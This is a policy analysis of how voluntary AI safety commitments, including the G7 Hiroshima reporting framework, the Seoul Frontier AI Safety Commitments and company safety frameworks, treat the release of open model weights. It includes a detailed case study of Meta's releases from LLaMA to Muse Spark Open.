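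The questionnaire has no question about publishing weights, so an organisation need not disclose whether it publishes them, who decides, or whether anyone tested the model after fine-tuning. The two closest questions are general ones about how the organisation decides a model is ready to leave development and how it handles misuse after deployment. An open-weight developer can answer both by describing only its hosted products.

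According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not verify the substance of its report. They may delist an organisation that acts contrary to its report, but in practice somebody else would have to notice the discrepancy. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for the American think tank Brookings, lists 24 reports from 2025, ranging from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60. It found the reports hard to compare and recommended stronger verification.

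### What developers wrote about their weights

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published that April, contains the most direct answer on weights. OpenAI "treats unreleased model weights as core intellectual property" and gives access only to people whose roles require it. Both statements closely follow commitment 3 of the White House text, including the word "unreleased", which the G7 code had dropped from its main sentence.

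OpenAI added that it handles model weights "exclusively within appropriately secured infrastructure". Four months later it published the weights of gpt-oss. If the statement had covered all weights, the release would have contradicted the report and given the OECD grounds to delist the company. The OECD kept the report on its list and published another from OpenAI in October 2026. This suggests that nobody reads Action 6 as a ban on publishing weights, although the OECD does not check the substance of reports and might have missed the contradiction.

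OpenAI's methods against misuse include automated classifiers, human reviewers, investigators and action "within the platform". These suited OpenAI in April 2025, when its current language models were all closed, but they do not work on copies of gpt-oss that other people run.

The Israeli developer AI21 wrote much less. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company works closely with its large cloud providers to secure weights, then repeats this in the next sentence with slightly different wording. It does not explain who at AI21 has access to the weights. The report mentions six times that the company recently released a model as open source, always as evidence of openness or research and never as a decision that carried risks. It also says that AI21 regularly audits "external usage of the models", but does not explain how the company could do this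 for a model that people have downloaded.

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that builds language models, did not mention weights in the security answer of its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The answer covers access control, software that monitors for insider misconduct, and a hotline for whistleblowers. In the section on benefits to society, Rakuten presents the release of its open models as "democratizing access to advanced AI technologies". The company answered "N/A" when asked how it shares the results of its risk evaluations with outsiders. In March 2026, it released Rakuten AI 3.0, its largest model so far, as another open model (Rakuten, 2026).

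Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is firmer about release. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until its methods can address the risk. Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient. The commitment resembles the preamble's warning about substantial risks, and Microsoft could apply it to the Phi models whose weights it publishes.

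### Who has reported

The OECD replaced the questionnaire in May 2026. Version 2.0 keeps the same sections but changes some of the questions and combines multiple choice with written answers, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It also separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each group can concentrate on the questions that concern it (OECD, 2026). This division suits open-weight models, because a company that runs someone else's published model for customers is often the only one able to monitor how those customers use it.

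More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version. They included Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere, which had released its Command A+ model with open weights that same month. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published these reports from developers that release weights:

| Developer | Reports published |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025, October 2026 |
| Microsoft | April 2025, October 2026 |
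| Rakuten | April 2025, October 2026 |
| Google | April 2025, probably October 2026 |
| AI21 | March 2025 |
| Cohere | October 2026 |
| Mistral | None, despite its pledge |
| Meta | None |
| Nvidia | None |

The G7's only tool for following up on the code has produced no information about how Meta and Nvidia, which are among the largest publishers of weights, protect a model before its release or decide to publish it. Neither company has broken a promise, because reporting is voluntary and neither was among the organisations that pledged in May.

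## The Seoul commitments of 2024

The G7 code warns against deploying systems that pose substantial risks but does not specify how much risk is too much. On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each company sets its own thresholds for when a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated. If a company cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it must not deploy the model. Each company also promised that, before the next summit in France in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this. By 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its list, four more companies had joined: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

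### The two passages on weights

The text begins with a list of eight "current best practices" that closely follows the eight White House commitments. The third item repeats the heading of White House commitment 3, including the words "proprietary and unreleased model weights", but omits the details under it. The Seoul list does not mention limiting access to weights or storing them securely. It also leaves out the phrase "unsanctioned release", which suggests that some releases are intended.

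Weights appear again in paragraph III, under which companies explain how they will keep risks within their thresholds. One of its examples is "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights". This wording drops "proprietary" but, like the White House text, covers only unreleased weights.

The White House commitment tied the level of protection for weights to their commercial value. Paragraph III instead treats security as a way to keep severe risks below a threshold, so protection should increase with the danger of the model. A developer that plans to release its weights openly next month can therefore no longer justify weak security by arguing that a leak would cost it little.

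Security controls reduce risk by keeping a model's weights from people who would do serious harm with them. If a company needs those controls to keep a model below its threshold, publishing the weights should take the model over the threshold, because those people could then get the weights. Paragraph III does not include this conclusion, because its example covers only unreleased weights. Any limit on publishing has to come from the paragraphs around it.

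### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Under paragraph II, companies set their thresholds, explain how they chose them, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close their models are to breaching the thresholds. They can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment. The main formal requirement is that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

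Each company sets its own threshold. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it does not need anyone's approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies had agreed to define the thresholds with governments and others before the French summit, which is more than the text requires. Separately, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to work together on such thresholds, and the ministers' statement provided for shared ones. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models, and cited a UN scientific panel's view that shared thresholds were urgently needed.

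Paragraph IV covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Companies set out processes for developing and deploying it further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. It is stronger than anything in the White House text. But each company judges its own compliance, because the test is whether "they assess" that the risk is low enough.

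The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Like the July version of the White House scope clause, this exempts a developer that stays slightly behind the leaders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. A company may be able to argue from that gap that its model does not match the frontier, though the gap makes little difference to safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. If open-weight models are several months behind, they may soon become as dangerous while remaining outside the definition.

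### Does "deploy" include publishing weights?

Paragraph IV prevents a company from publishing weights only if publishing counts as deploying, the company takes account of what people can do to a downloaded model, and the resulting risk reaches the company's threshold.

The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", which could mean only running a model for users in a product or service, or making it available to others in any way, including as a download.

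The wording gives the narrow sense some support. The text uses "unreleased" for weights and "deploy" for models, so a company could argue that releasing weights is different from deploying a model. Some companies also use the two words side by side. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Meta's plans for when a model is "deployed or released".

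Other documents use "deployment" in the wide sense, which includes releasing weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* refers to models "deployed with open weights", and OpenAI's framework lists "releasing weights" among the changes in deployment conditions that call for a new assessment. They cannot prove what the drafters meant in May 2024, but they show that the wide sense is ordinary usage in the field.

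The purpose of paragraph IV is a better argument for the wide sense. The paragraph's promise applies to extreme cases, in which no available mitigation can keep a severe risk below the threshold. It would be strange to forbid a company to offer such a model through a service it can shut down, yet let it publish weights it can never take back. The wide sense is therefore more reasonable, although a company that prefers the narrow one can point to the missing definition.

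Under Paragraph I, risk assessments should consider the context of deployment, the "foreseeable use and misuse" of the model, and how well the mitigations work. For published weights, foreseeable misuse includes removing the safeguards through further training. METR notes that deployment mitigations are effective only while the developer securely holds the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* states that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, but adds that it is still unclear how to estimate this harm rigorously.

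A sound risk assessment under paragraph I would therefore treat a model's refusals as weak protection and filters that users can switch off as no protection. The text doesn't mention fine-tuning, and its sentence on misuse uses "should" rather than "will". But a developer that tested the model only with its refusals intact could hardly claim to have considered how well its mitigations work.

The threshold is the weakest part of the case because each company sets its own. A company that wants to publish can choose a high threshold. It can also measure its model against what is already available, or count only the risk from the version it uploads, with all safeguards in place.

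### A model that is safe only behind a service

Suppose a company tests its models with 1,000 questions they should refuse because the answers would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It treats the risk as intolerable if a model answers 50 or more. Similarly, according to METR, xAI deploys a system only if the system answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

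The company's new model is trained to refuse such questions but still answers 60 of them. In the company's own service, a separate filter blocks 45 of those answers, so users get 15. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter and get all 60. If they also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, the model answers 900.

| Company's next step | Wide reading of "deploy" | Narrow reading of "deploy" |
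|---|---|---|
| Sell access through its own service | Allowed, because users get 15 answers | Allowed, because users get 15 answers |
| Assess the downloadable version | Required before publication | Covered only by the general duty to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle" |
| Publish the weights | Forbidden unless the model answers fewer than 50 questions even after fine-tuning | Not forbidden |

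Under the wide reading, training the model to refuse all 1,000 questions would not help the company, because fine-tuning could still bring back the 900 answers. The company would have to remove the knowledge itself, for example by filtering the training data and training a new model. Otherwise it could publish a weaker model or keep this one closed.

The narrow reading permits publication, but the thresholds in paragraph II apply to risks "posed by a model or system", however people obtain it. Once the weights are public and people can strip the safeguards, the model poses a risk above the threshold, so under paragraph IV the company may not develop or deploy it further. The company would have to stop improving the model and selling access to it, while everyone else could keep using downloaded copies. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, which is another reason to prefer the wide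 reading.

The example also depends on how the company defines its threshold. Suppose it applies the limit only to the model as uploaded, then improves the refusals until that version answers 40 questions. The model passes, although it would still answer 900 after fine-tuning. Such a threshold fits badly with paragraph I, but paragraph II lets companies define thresholds by "implemented safeguards", and no outside body can reject the definition.

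Two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model, both citing the Seoul commitments. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can currently consider a model too dangerous to release with open weights while another publishes it with minimal evaluation. They found no commonly adopted standard for such decisions.

### Open release in the companies' frameworks

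The latest edition of METR's comparison, from December 2025, covers twelve frameworks and identifies nine elements they commonly share. Releasing weights openly is not one of them. The table compares this edition's counts with those in the March 2025 edition, which covered the same twelve companies.

| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | Frameworks with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
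| Security of model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Mitigations for deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Updates to the framework | 12 | 12 |

More frameworks protect weights than contain thresholds or conditions for halting deployment. Thresholds and halting conditions matter most for open-weight developers because they are the only parts of the Seoul text that could stop a release. According to METR, the frameworks of Cohere and Nvidia, which both publish weights, have neither, although Nvidia's provides for pausing development. METR counts only capability thresholds, while the Seoul text also allows other kinds, so these counts do not prove that either company breached the commitments.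 They do suggest that both companies responded without specifying what would stop them from releasing a model.

Among the passages METR quotes, those from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta deal most directly with a developer's decision to release weights. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change in deployment conditions and requires a new assessment if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. It also gives fine-tuning as an example of testing "if the weights will be released". These provisions come close to what the Seoul text requires under the wide reading, though OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

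Google DeepMind's framework includes open release in its conditions for developing or deploying a model that has reached one of its thresholds for misuse. One condition concerns mitigations such as safety training and monitoring. The other concerns the security of the weights, and Google can meet it in any of three ways:

- by protecting the weights at the level the framework recommends
- by finding that its security is otherwise adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models
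- by finding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks

The third option has no counterpart in the Seoul text. Paragraph IV requires a company to keep risks below its threshold and makes no exception for a model with large benefits. Google could reply that its capability levels only trigger a review, and that it weighs benefits to decide which risks are intolerable. That reply is consistent with the Seoul text, which lets companies define their own thresholds, but outsiders then cannot tell in advance which models Google would keep closed.

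The second option could also weaken over time. If a competitor publishes the weights of a similar model, those weights have no security, and Google could match that level without securing its own. The framework's wording permits this reasoning but does not require it.

Meta's framework makes security measures for moderate-risk models depend on the "release strategy" and says not to release high-risk models. The other frameworks in METR's comparison address open release only indirectly, if at all. Nvidia will "initially" restrict access to the weights of a model with frontier capabilities, which leaves it free to publish them later. Magic, which builds coding models, acknowledges that its mitigations generally work only while it securely holds its models.

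In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. At least three of these, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, publish weights. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish a framework, which matches METR's list if the eight include IBM and Samsung.

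Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues. They point out that many risk management protocols assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. They conclude that open-weight models need a different margin of safety, with action triggered at a lower level of dangerous capability than for a closed model.

METR's counts are now a year old, and at least one of the frameworks has changed since then. The December edition used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 from February 2026 and several later ones, up to 3.4.

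### Criticism and replies

Infosecurity Magazine reported two reactions from May 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but said regulation would have to accompany it. Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop called the commitments "a classic case of empty promises" and complained that the principles were vague.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a company could satisfy every paragraph of the commitments without showing that its thresholds were in the right place or its mitigations sufficient. It called these two aspects "absolutely crucial" but acknowledged that they were hard to write commitments about. It also suggested that the text might be the best commitment possible short of all the companies adopting one specific policy.

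That was a reasonable defence in 2024, when governments had no shared thresholds either. Publishing even a badly placed threshold also gives outsiders something to criticise. The defence weakens the longer the promised shared thresholds fail to appear, especially for open-weight models, where a mistake about the threshold is permanent.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' written frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

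The companies could object that aviation had decades to develop its standards, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores are also based on written commitments, and a company may do more than it has written down.

But some of the shortcomings they found are failures by the Seoul text's own standards. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An outsider can hardly assess whether a company has breached such a threshold, although the text requires that this be possible. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The text allows companies to change their approach only if they publicly explain why.

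They also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. This is especially relevant to open weights because each published model adds to what malicious users can already do, so the next release appears to add less. A series of releases could then make a dangerous capability available to everybody, even though each company had judged its own contribution small.

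The best-known accusation that a company broke the commitments concerns a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The campaign group PauseAI gives the timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google released the model to everyone for free on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety testing information. In early April, its head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental". Google published the safety report on 16 April but didn't mention outside testers. It updated the report on 28 April to mention them, but didn't name them.

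PauseAI argued that Google had violated the spirit of paragraph I, on risk assessment. It also alleged an explicit breach of paragraph VIII, because Google had not stated whether governments took part in the testing. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of breaking its commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

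The complaint under paragraph VIII is stronger, because Google did not answer reporters' direct questions about the institute's role in April. Paragraph I requires an assessment before deployment, and Google said it had tested the model internally before release. The text sets no deadline for publishing the results.

A company can use an unclear label such as "experimental" to postpone what outsiders expect at a launch. Google applied the label to a service it could have withdrawn if later tests had gone badly. A developer could not withdraw published weights, so it would need to finish its assessment before uploading them, even if it called them experimental.

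## Meta: from Llama 2 to Muse

Meta published the weights of its main language models for almost three years before it kept a major one closed in April 2026. Its releases began before the first voluntary commitment and continued under all of them, so they show how much each commitment constrained a company that wanted to release its weights.

### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted them online. According to Kahn's *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge* (2023), an article in Fortune, the leak allegedly came from one of Meta's research partners. The leak did not break any commitment to the White House, because the White House had not yet asked AI companies to make any.

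On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak of LLaMA. They argued that the leak followed from Meta's own release decision, because the company had put so few controls on the model that it should have expected it to spread. They also asked how Meta had assessed the risk of misuse before sharing the model. White House commitment 3, made about six weeks later, deals with the narrower problem of weights getting out against the developer's will.

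On 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, this time for anyone to download. Three days later it joined the White House commitments. The commitments did not apply to Llama 2, because they covered only future models stronger than the industry frontier, and Llama 2 was already public and weaker than GPT-4.

Kahn asked Meta how its promise to protect weights fitted with its support for open release. A spokesperson replied that open release shares the benefits of AI widely and lets "an open community" keep finding and fixing weaknesses. The spokesperson added that Meta had tested Llama 2 and trained it to resist the prompts that its experts and some outside partners thought most likely to lead to crime, hateful content or unqualified advice.

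Kahn concluded that Meta would carry on as before and, if anyone challenged a future release, would answer that it had considered the security risks, as called for in the White House fact sheet. He objected that people who have the weights can adjust them to remove any guardrails Meta has added. He thought that neither Meta nor any regulator could escape this problem, and that the Biden administration had not fully faced it.

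The research that Casper and colleagues later reviewed shows that he was right about the guardrails. But his objection is to open release itself, and it does not show that Meta had broken its word or planned to. Meta's reply was also incomplete, because it defended open release in general without naming any risk that would lead the company to withhold a model's weights. Commitment 3 did not require Meta to name one.

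Kahn also wrote that another leak like LLaMA's would "clearly violate the pledge". That overstates the formal text, which commits the companies to investing in safeguards and would not have covered a model so far behind GPT-4. The claim fits the fact sheet better, since the companies agree there that weights should be released only when the developer intends it.

### Llama 3.1 405B

The scope clause first became a serious question for Meta on 23 July 2024, when it published Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*. Earlier Llama models had clearly trailed the best closed ones, but Zuckerberg introduced this one as the first frontier-level open model.

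Whether the White House commitments covered Llama 3.1 405B depends on how one reads "current" in the July 2023 scope clause. If it means at the signing, the model was arguably in scope because it had a reasonable claim to be stronger than GPT-4 as it then stood. If it means at release, the model was out of scope because it was only roughly level with the leading models of July 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

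The Seoul commitments, which Meta had joined two months earlier, fit the model better. They apply to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so Meta could hardly advertise a frontier-level model and deny that it was frontier AI. However, the companies had until February 2025 to publish their thresholds, and Meta released its strongest model after promising to define intolerable risk but before doing so.

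This mattered less than it might have, because Meta did test the model. Its technical paper on Llama 3 describes trials in which volunteers attempted hacking tasks, or planned chemical and biological attacks, with and without the model's help. Meta reported no significant benefit from the model. If the White House commitments on red-teaming and public reporting applied, Meta had done much to meet both, although nobody outside the company had agreed what result would have been bad enough to stop the release.

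In a letter published with the model, Zuckerberg made a commercial and a safety argument for openness. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes both. He argued that competition would keep the leading models close in capability, so publishing one "isn't giving away a massive advantage over the next best models". He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

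Both arguments work best for a company that is level with its competitors or slightly behind them. A company well ahead would give away a large advantage by publishing its weights, and would release capabilities that nobody else had yet prepared for. In a podcast interview the same year, Zuckerberg acknowledged that a significant change in what AI could do might make open release unsafe (Fortune, 2025). In the 2024 letter, he also expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from the following year.

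That plan failed, but the tone of Meta's statements changed anyway. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote a second letter, about what he called superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity). *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* highlighted his promise to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The letter cited new safety concerns, but a company that hoped to overtake its rivals would also have had a commercial reason to make that promise.

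### The Frontier AI Framework

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) set the thresholds that the company had promised in Seoul for deciding when to take precautions. The framework is dated 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit where the thresholds were due. It also states that Meta intends to keep releasing models openly.

The framework starts from catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. An outcome qualifies only if it is plausible, catastrophic, not achievable with existing tools ("net new") and either immediate or impossible to remedy. For each outcome, Meta and outside experts write threat scenarios. One describes an AI that breaks into the network of a company with excellent security and steals its secrets, without human help and for much less than criminals now charge. Meta then tests whether a model has the abilities the scenario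 requires. If it has them all, Meta tests whether the model could carry out the scenario.

The results place the model at one of three levels. "Uplift" means the extra help a model gives someone attempting a threat scenario.

| Level | Test | Consequence for the model | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release strategy |
| High | Significant uplift, but the model does not enable any scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Access for a core research team; protection against hacking and theft |
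| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate this in the planned form of deployment | Stop development | Access for a small number of experts; protection as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |

The entry for the high risk level in Meta's framework is "Do not release", which covers both products and downloadable weights because the framework uses "release" for both. For an open-weight developer, this was an advance on the White House and Seoul texts, neither of which clearly rules out publishing a dangerous model's weights.

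The security column is weaker. Protection at the moderate level depends on the release strategy, so a model whose weights will soon be public can have light security. The White House commitment has no such exception. The allowance for what is "commercially practicable" is also oddly placed, because it qualifies the protection of critical models, whose theft would be the worst, but does not appear at the high level.

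The phrase "uniquely enable" is the most questionable part of the framework, because it makes a model's level depend on what else attackers can use. Suppose Meta builds a model that could carry out the whole attack on the well-protected company, but a competitor has already published one that can do the same. Meta's model is then not critical, because it does not uniquely enable the attack. It does not fit the definition of high either, which covers models that help with a scenario without enabling it. If Meta measures uplift against what attackers already have, the model could count as moderate, and Meta could release it.

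Stelling and colleagues criticised several companies for measuring risk against their competitors in this way. Meta could reply that a release does little harm if it adds nothing to what criminals can already do, and that withholding it would deprive everyone else of a useful model. This is a fair defence of a single release, but it is less convincing if the competitor's model is closed, because its developer can ban attackers and Meta cannot do so once it has published the weights. The 2025 framework does not specify whether a closed model counts as an existing tool.

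The levels also depend on judgement more than the table suggests. Meta admitted in a footnote that the science of evaluation was too immature to measure uplift definitively, so senior staff would make the final assessment after hearing from experts. That was honest, and probably unavoidable in early 2025, but an outsider would have had no number to check Meta's assessment against.

### The framework that replaced it

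On 7 April 2026 Meta replaced these rules with version 2, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model now reaches the high level if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor in it. The older phrase now describes only one of the two ways a model can reach the critical level. Meta also added a third area of risk, the loss of human control over AI.

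The baseline for comparison changed too. An outcome is now "net new" if people could not achieve it using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Several threat scenarios likewise compare an attack's cost with what would be possible without frontier AI. A competitor's open model therefore no longer makes Meta's own model look harmless, which removes much of the problem with "uniquely enable".

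The consequences became milder even though the tests became stricter. The high level went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the critical level from stopping development to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may go ahead once it has validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. The old version already allowed something similar in practice, because Meta was supposed to reduce a high risk to moderate and could release moderate-risk models. But under the old version a high-risk model stayed inside the company by default, and the new table has no such default.

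The Seoul commitments call for a public explanation of such changes, and Meta promises in its framework to give one in the change log. The log for version 2 describes the new consequences accurately but gives no reason for them. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that introduced the new version, calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous" and does not mention the removal of "Do not release".

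For open weights, however, version 2 is more demanding than its labels suggest. It defines deployment to include "open release", a broad reading of a word that the Seoul text left undefined. Before publishing weights, Meta will train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most a user could get out of it. It will also test its safeguards against adversaries who can retrain the model, whereas for a closed service it needs to consider only those who try to get around the safeguards with prompts.

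A model can therefore be safe enough to sell as a closed product but too dangerous to publish. For a model that reaches the high risk level for biological weapons, Meta's example of an acceptable result is refusing, or safely answering, at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting round refusals. A closed model with good filters could pass, but a downloaded copy would probably fail after a little fine-tuning. If Meta tests open releases against the adversaries it describes, few high-risk models should qualify for publication unless the company first removes the dangerous knowledge.

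Whether it does so rigorously depends on its own executives. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides on each deployment. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the models. The framework therefore makes him responsible for restraining his own products, with only general oversight of compliance from the board of directors.

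Version 2 requires a preparedness report for each frontier release, with an overview of how Meta protects its weights. This is an improvement for Meta, which scored zero for weight security in Wang and colleagues' assessment because such information was missing.

### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta launched Muse Spark, its first major model since Llama 4, one day after the new framework came out. Unlike the Llama models, it was available only through Meta's own services. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to publish versions of its new models eventually, but before doing so wanted to keep some parts proprietary and make sure the models added no new level of safety risk.

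Wang said that Meta withheld the weights for safety reasons, because its checks had shown Muse Spark to be unsuitable for open release. Meta's post about its safety work does not give this reason. It reports strong safeguards in every category the company measured and concludes that the model lacked the autonomy to pose a risk of escaping human control. It also states that the same standards apply to open and closed models.

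These statements are compatible. Some of the protections described in the post, such as guardrails built into Meta's products and automated monitoring of live traffic, work only on Meta's own systems. A model that passed with these protections could fail without them, and version 2 calls for that comparison. Wang's explanation is therefore credible, but confirming it would require evidence of what Muse Spark could do after someone had fine-tuned away its refusals, which the announcement did not include.

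Meta also had good business reasons to withhold the weights. It had spent nine months rebuilding its methods, according to Fortune (2026), and claimed that Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Anyone who downloaded the weights could have studied the architecture and run a competing service on it. Meta has since begun to offer the Muse models to other developers through its own service, a business that it did not have in the early Llama years and that publishing the weights could hurt.

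Closing the weights did not conflict with the voluntary commitments, none of which requires a company to publish anything. But it made commitment 3 more relevant to Meta, because the duty to guard the weights would no longer end within months, as it had with each Llama model.

### From Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

Four months later Meta resumed releasing open-weight models. On 10 August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). It also promised to release an open version of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", in the words of Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

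| Date in 2026 | Model | Status of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Published |
| 10 August | Muse Spark 1.2, already on the market | Meta promises to publish a version |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision announced |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark 1.2, under the name Muse Spark Open | Published |

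Meta took a little over nine weeks to keep its promise. In the meantime it launched Muse Spark 1.3, and Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company would not say whether it would release that model's weights. The model that came out on 15 October had a new name, but PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it was Muse Spark 1.2.

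Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it. This weakens the argument that only well-resourced actors can run the largest open models, because two such machines, though expensive for a household, are well within the means of a small criminal group. Retraining the whole model still requires much more hardware.

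Meta describes the safety work in three short paragraphs. It says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own. It then evaluated the model under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, a name that does not appear in the April document, and found that the model met the thresholds for release. The model card, a technical description that accompanies the download, gives detailed results. Meta promised a full evaluation report soon.

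The announcement omits the most important result, how the model behaves after users fine-tune it, even though Meta recommends tools for fine-tuning and customisation is one of the main attractions of having the weights. Meta's claim of "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" is almost word for word what it wrote in April about Muse Spark, whose weights it withheld, so the same finding cannot explain both decisions.

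The White House commitments probably imposed no model-specific duty on the release of Muse Spark 1.2. The model was weaker than Meta's own Muse Wonder, so it was behind the frontier on the moving interpretation of the scope clause. The Seoul definition may have excluded it for a similar reason. Meta evaluated it anyway, which counts in the company's favour. The promise made in Seoul is probably part of the reason Meta has a framework with thresholds for open release.

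Meta's April framework calls for updating the preparedness report "promptly" when a model moves from closed deployment to open release. That wording allows the update to come after the weights are released, when it is too late for outsiders to object.

### Zuckerberg's essay

Zuckerberg explained the change of direction in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words that Meta published with Muse Glimmer. He argued that the greatest danger of superintelligence is control by a few companies or governments, and that distributing it widely lets people and institutions check each other. Platformer, a technology newsletter, found it worrying that he had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power and set aside whether anyone can control the systems.

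The essay says little about how Meta decides which weights to publish. In its most relevant passage, on biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg noted that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He said he would adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". A company can follow that policy with a closed model, but once it has published the weights, it can change only later releases.

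This approach also differs from Meta's framework, which requires tests for biological risk before any deployment. The two could be compatible if the framework governs releases and the essay describes a general attitude. But many test results are ambiguous, and then the attitude of the people who interpret them matters.

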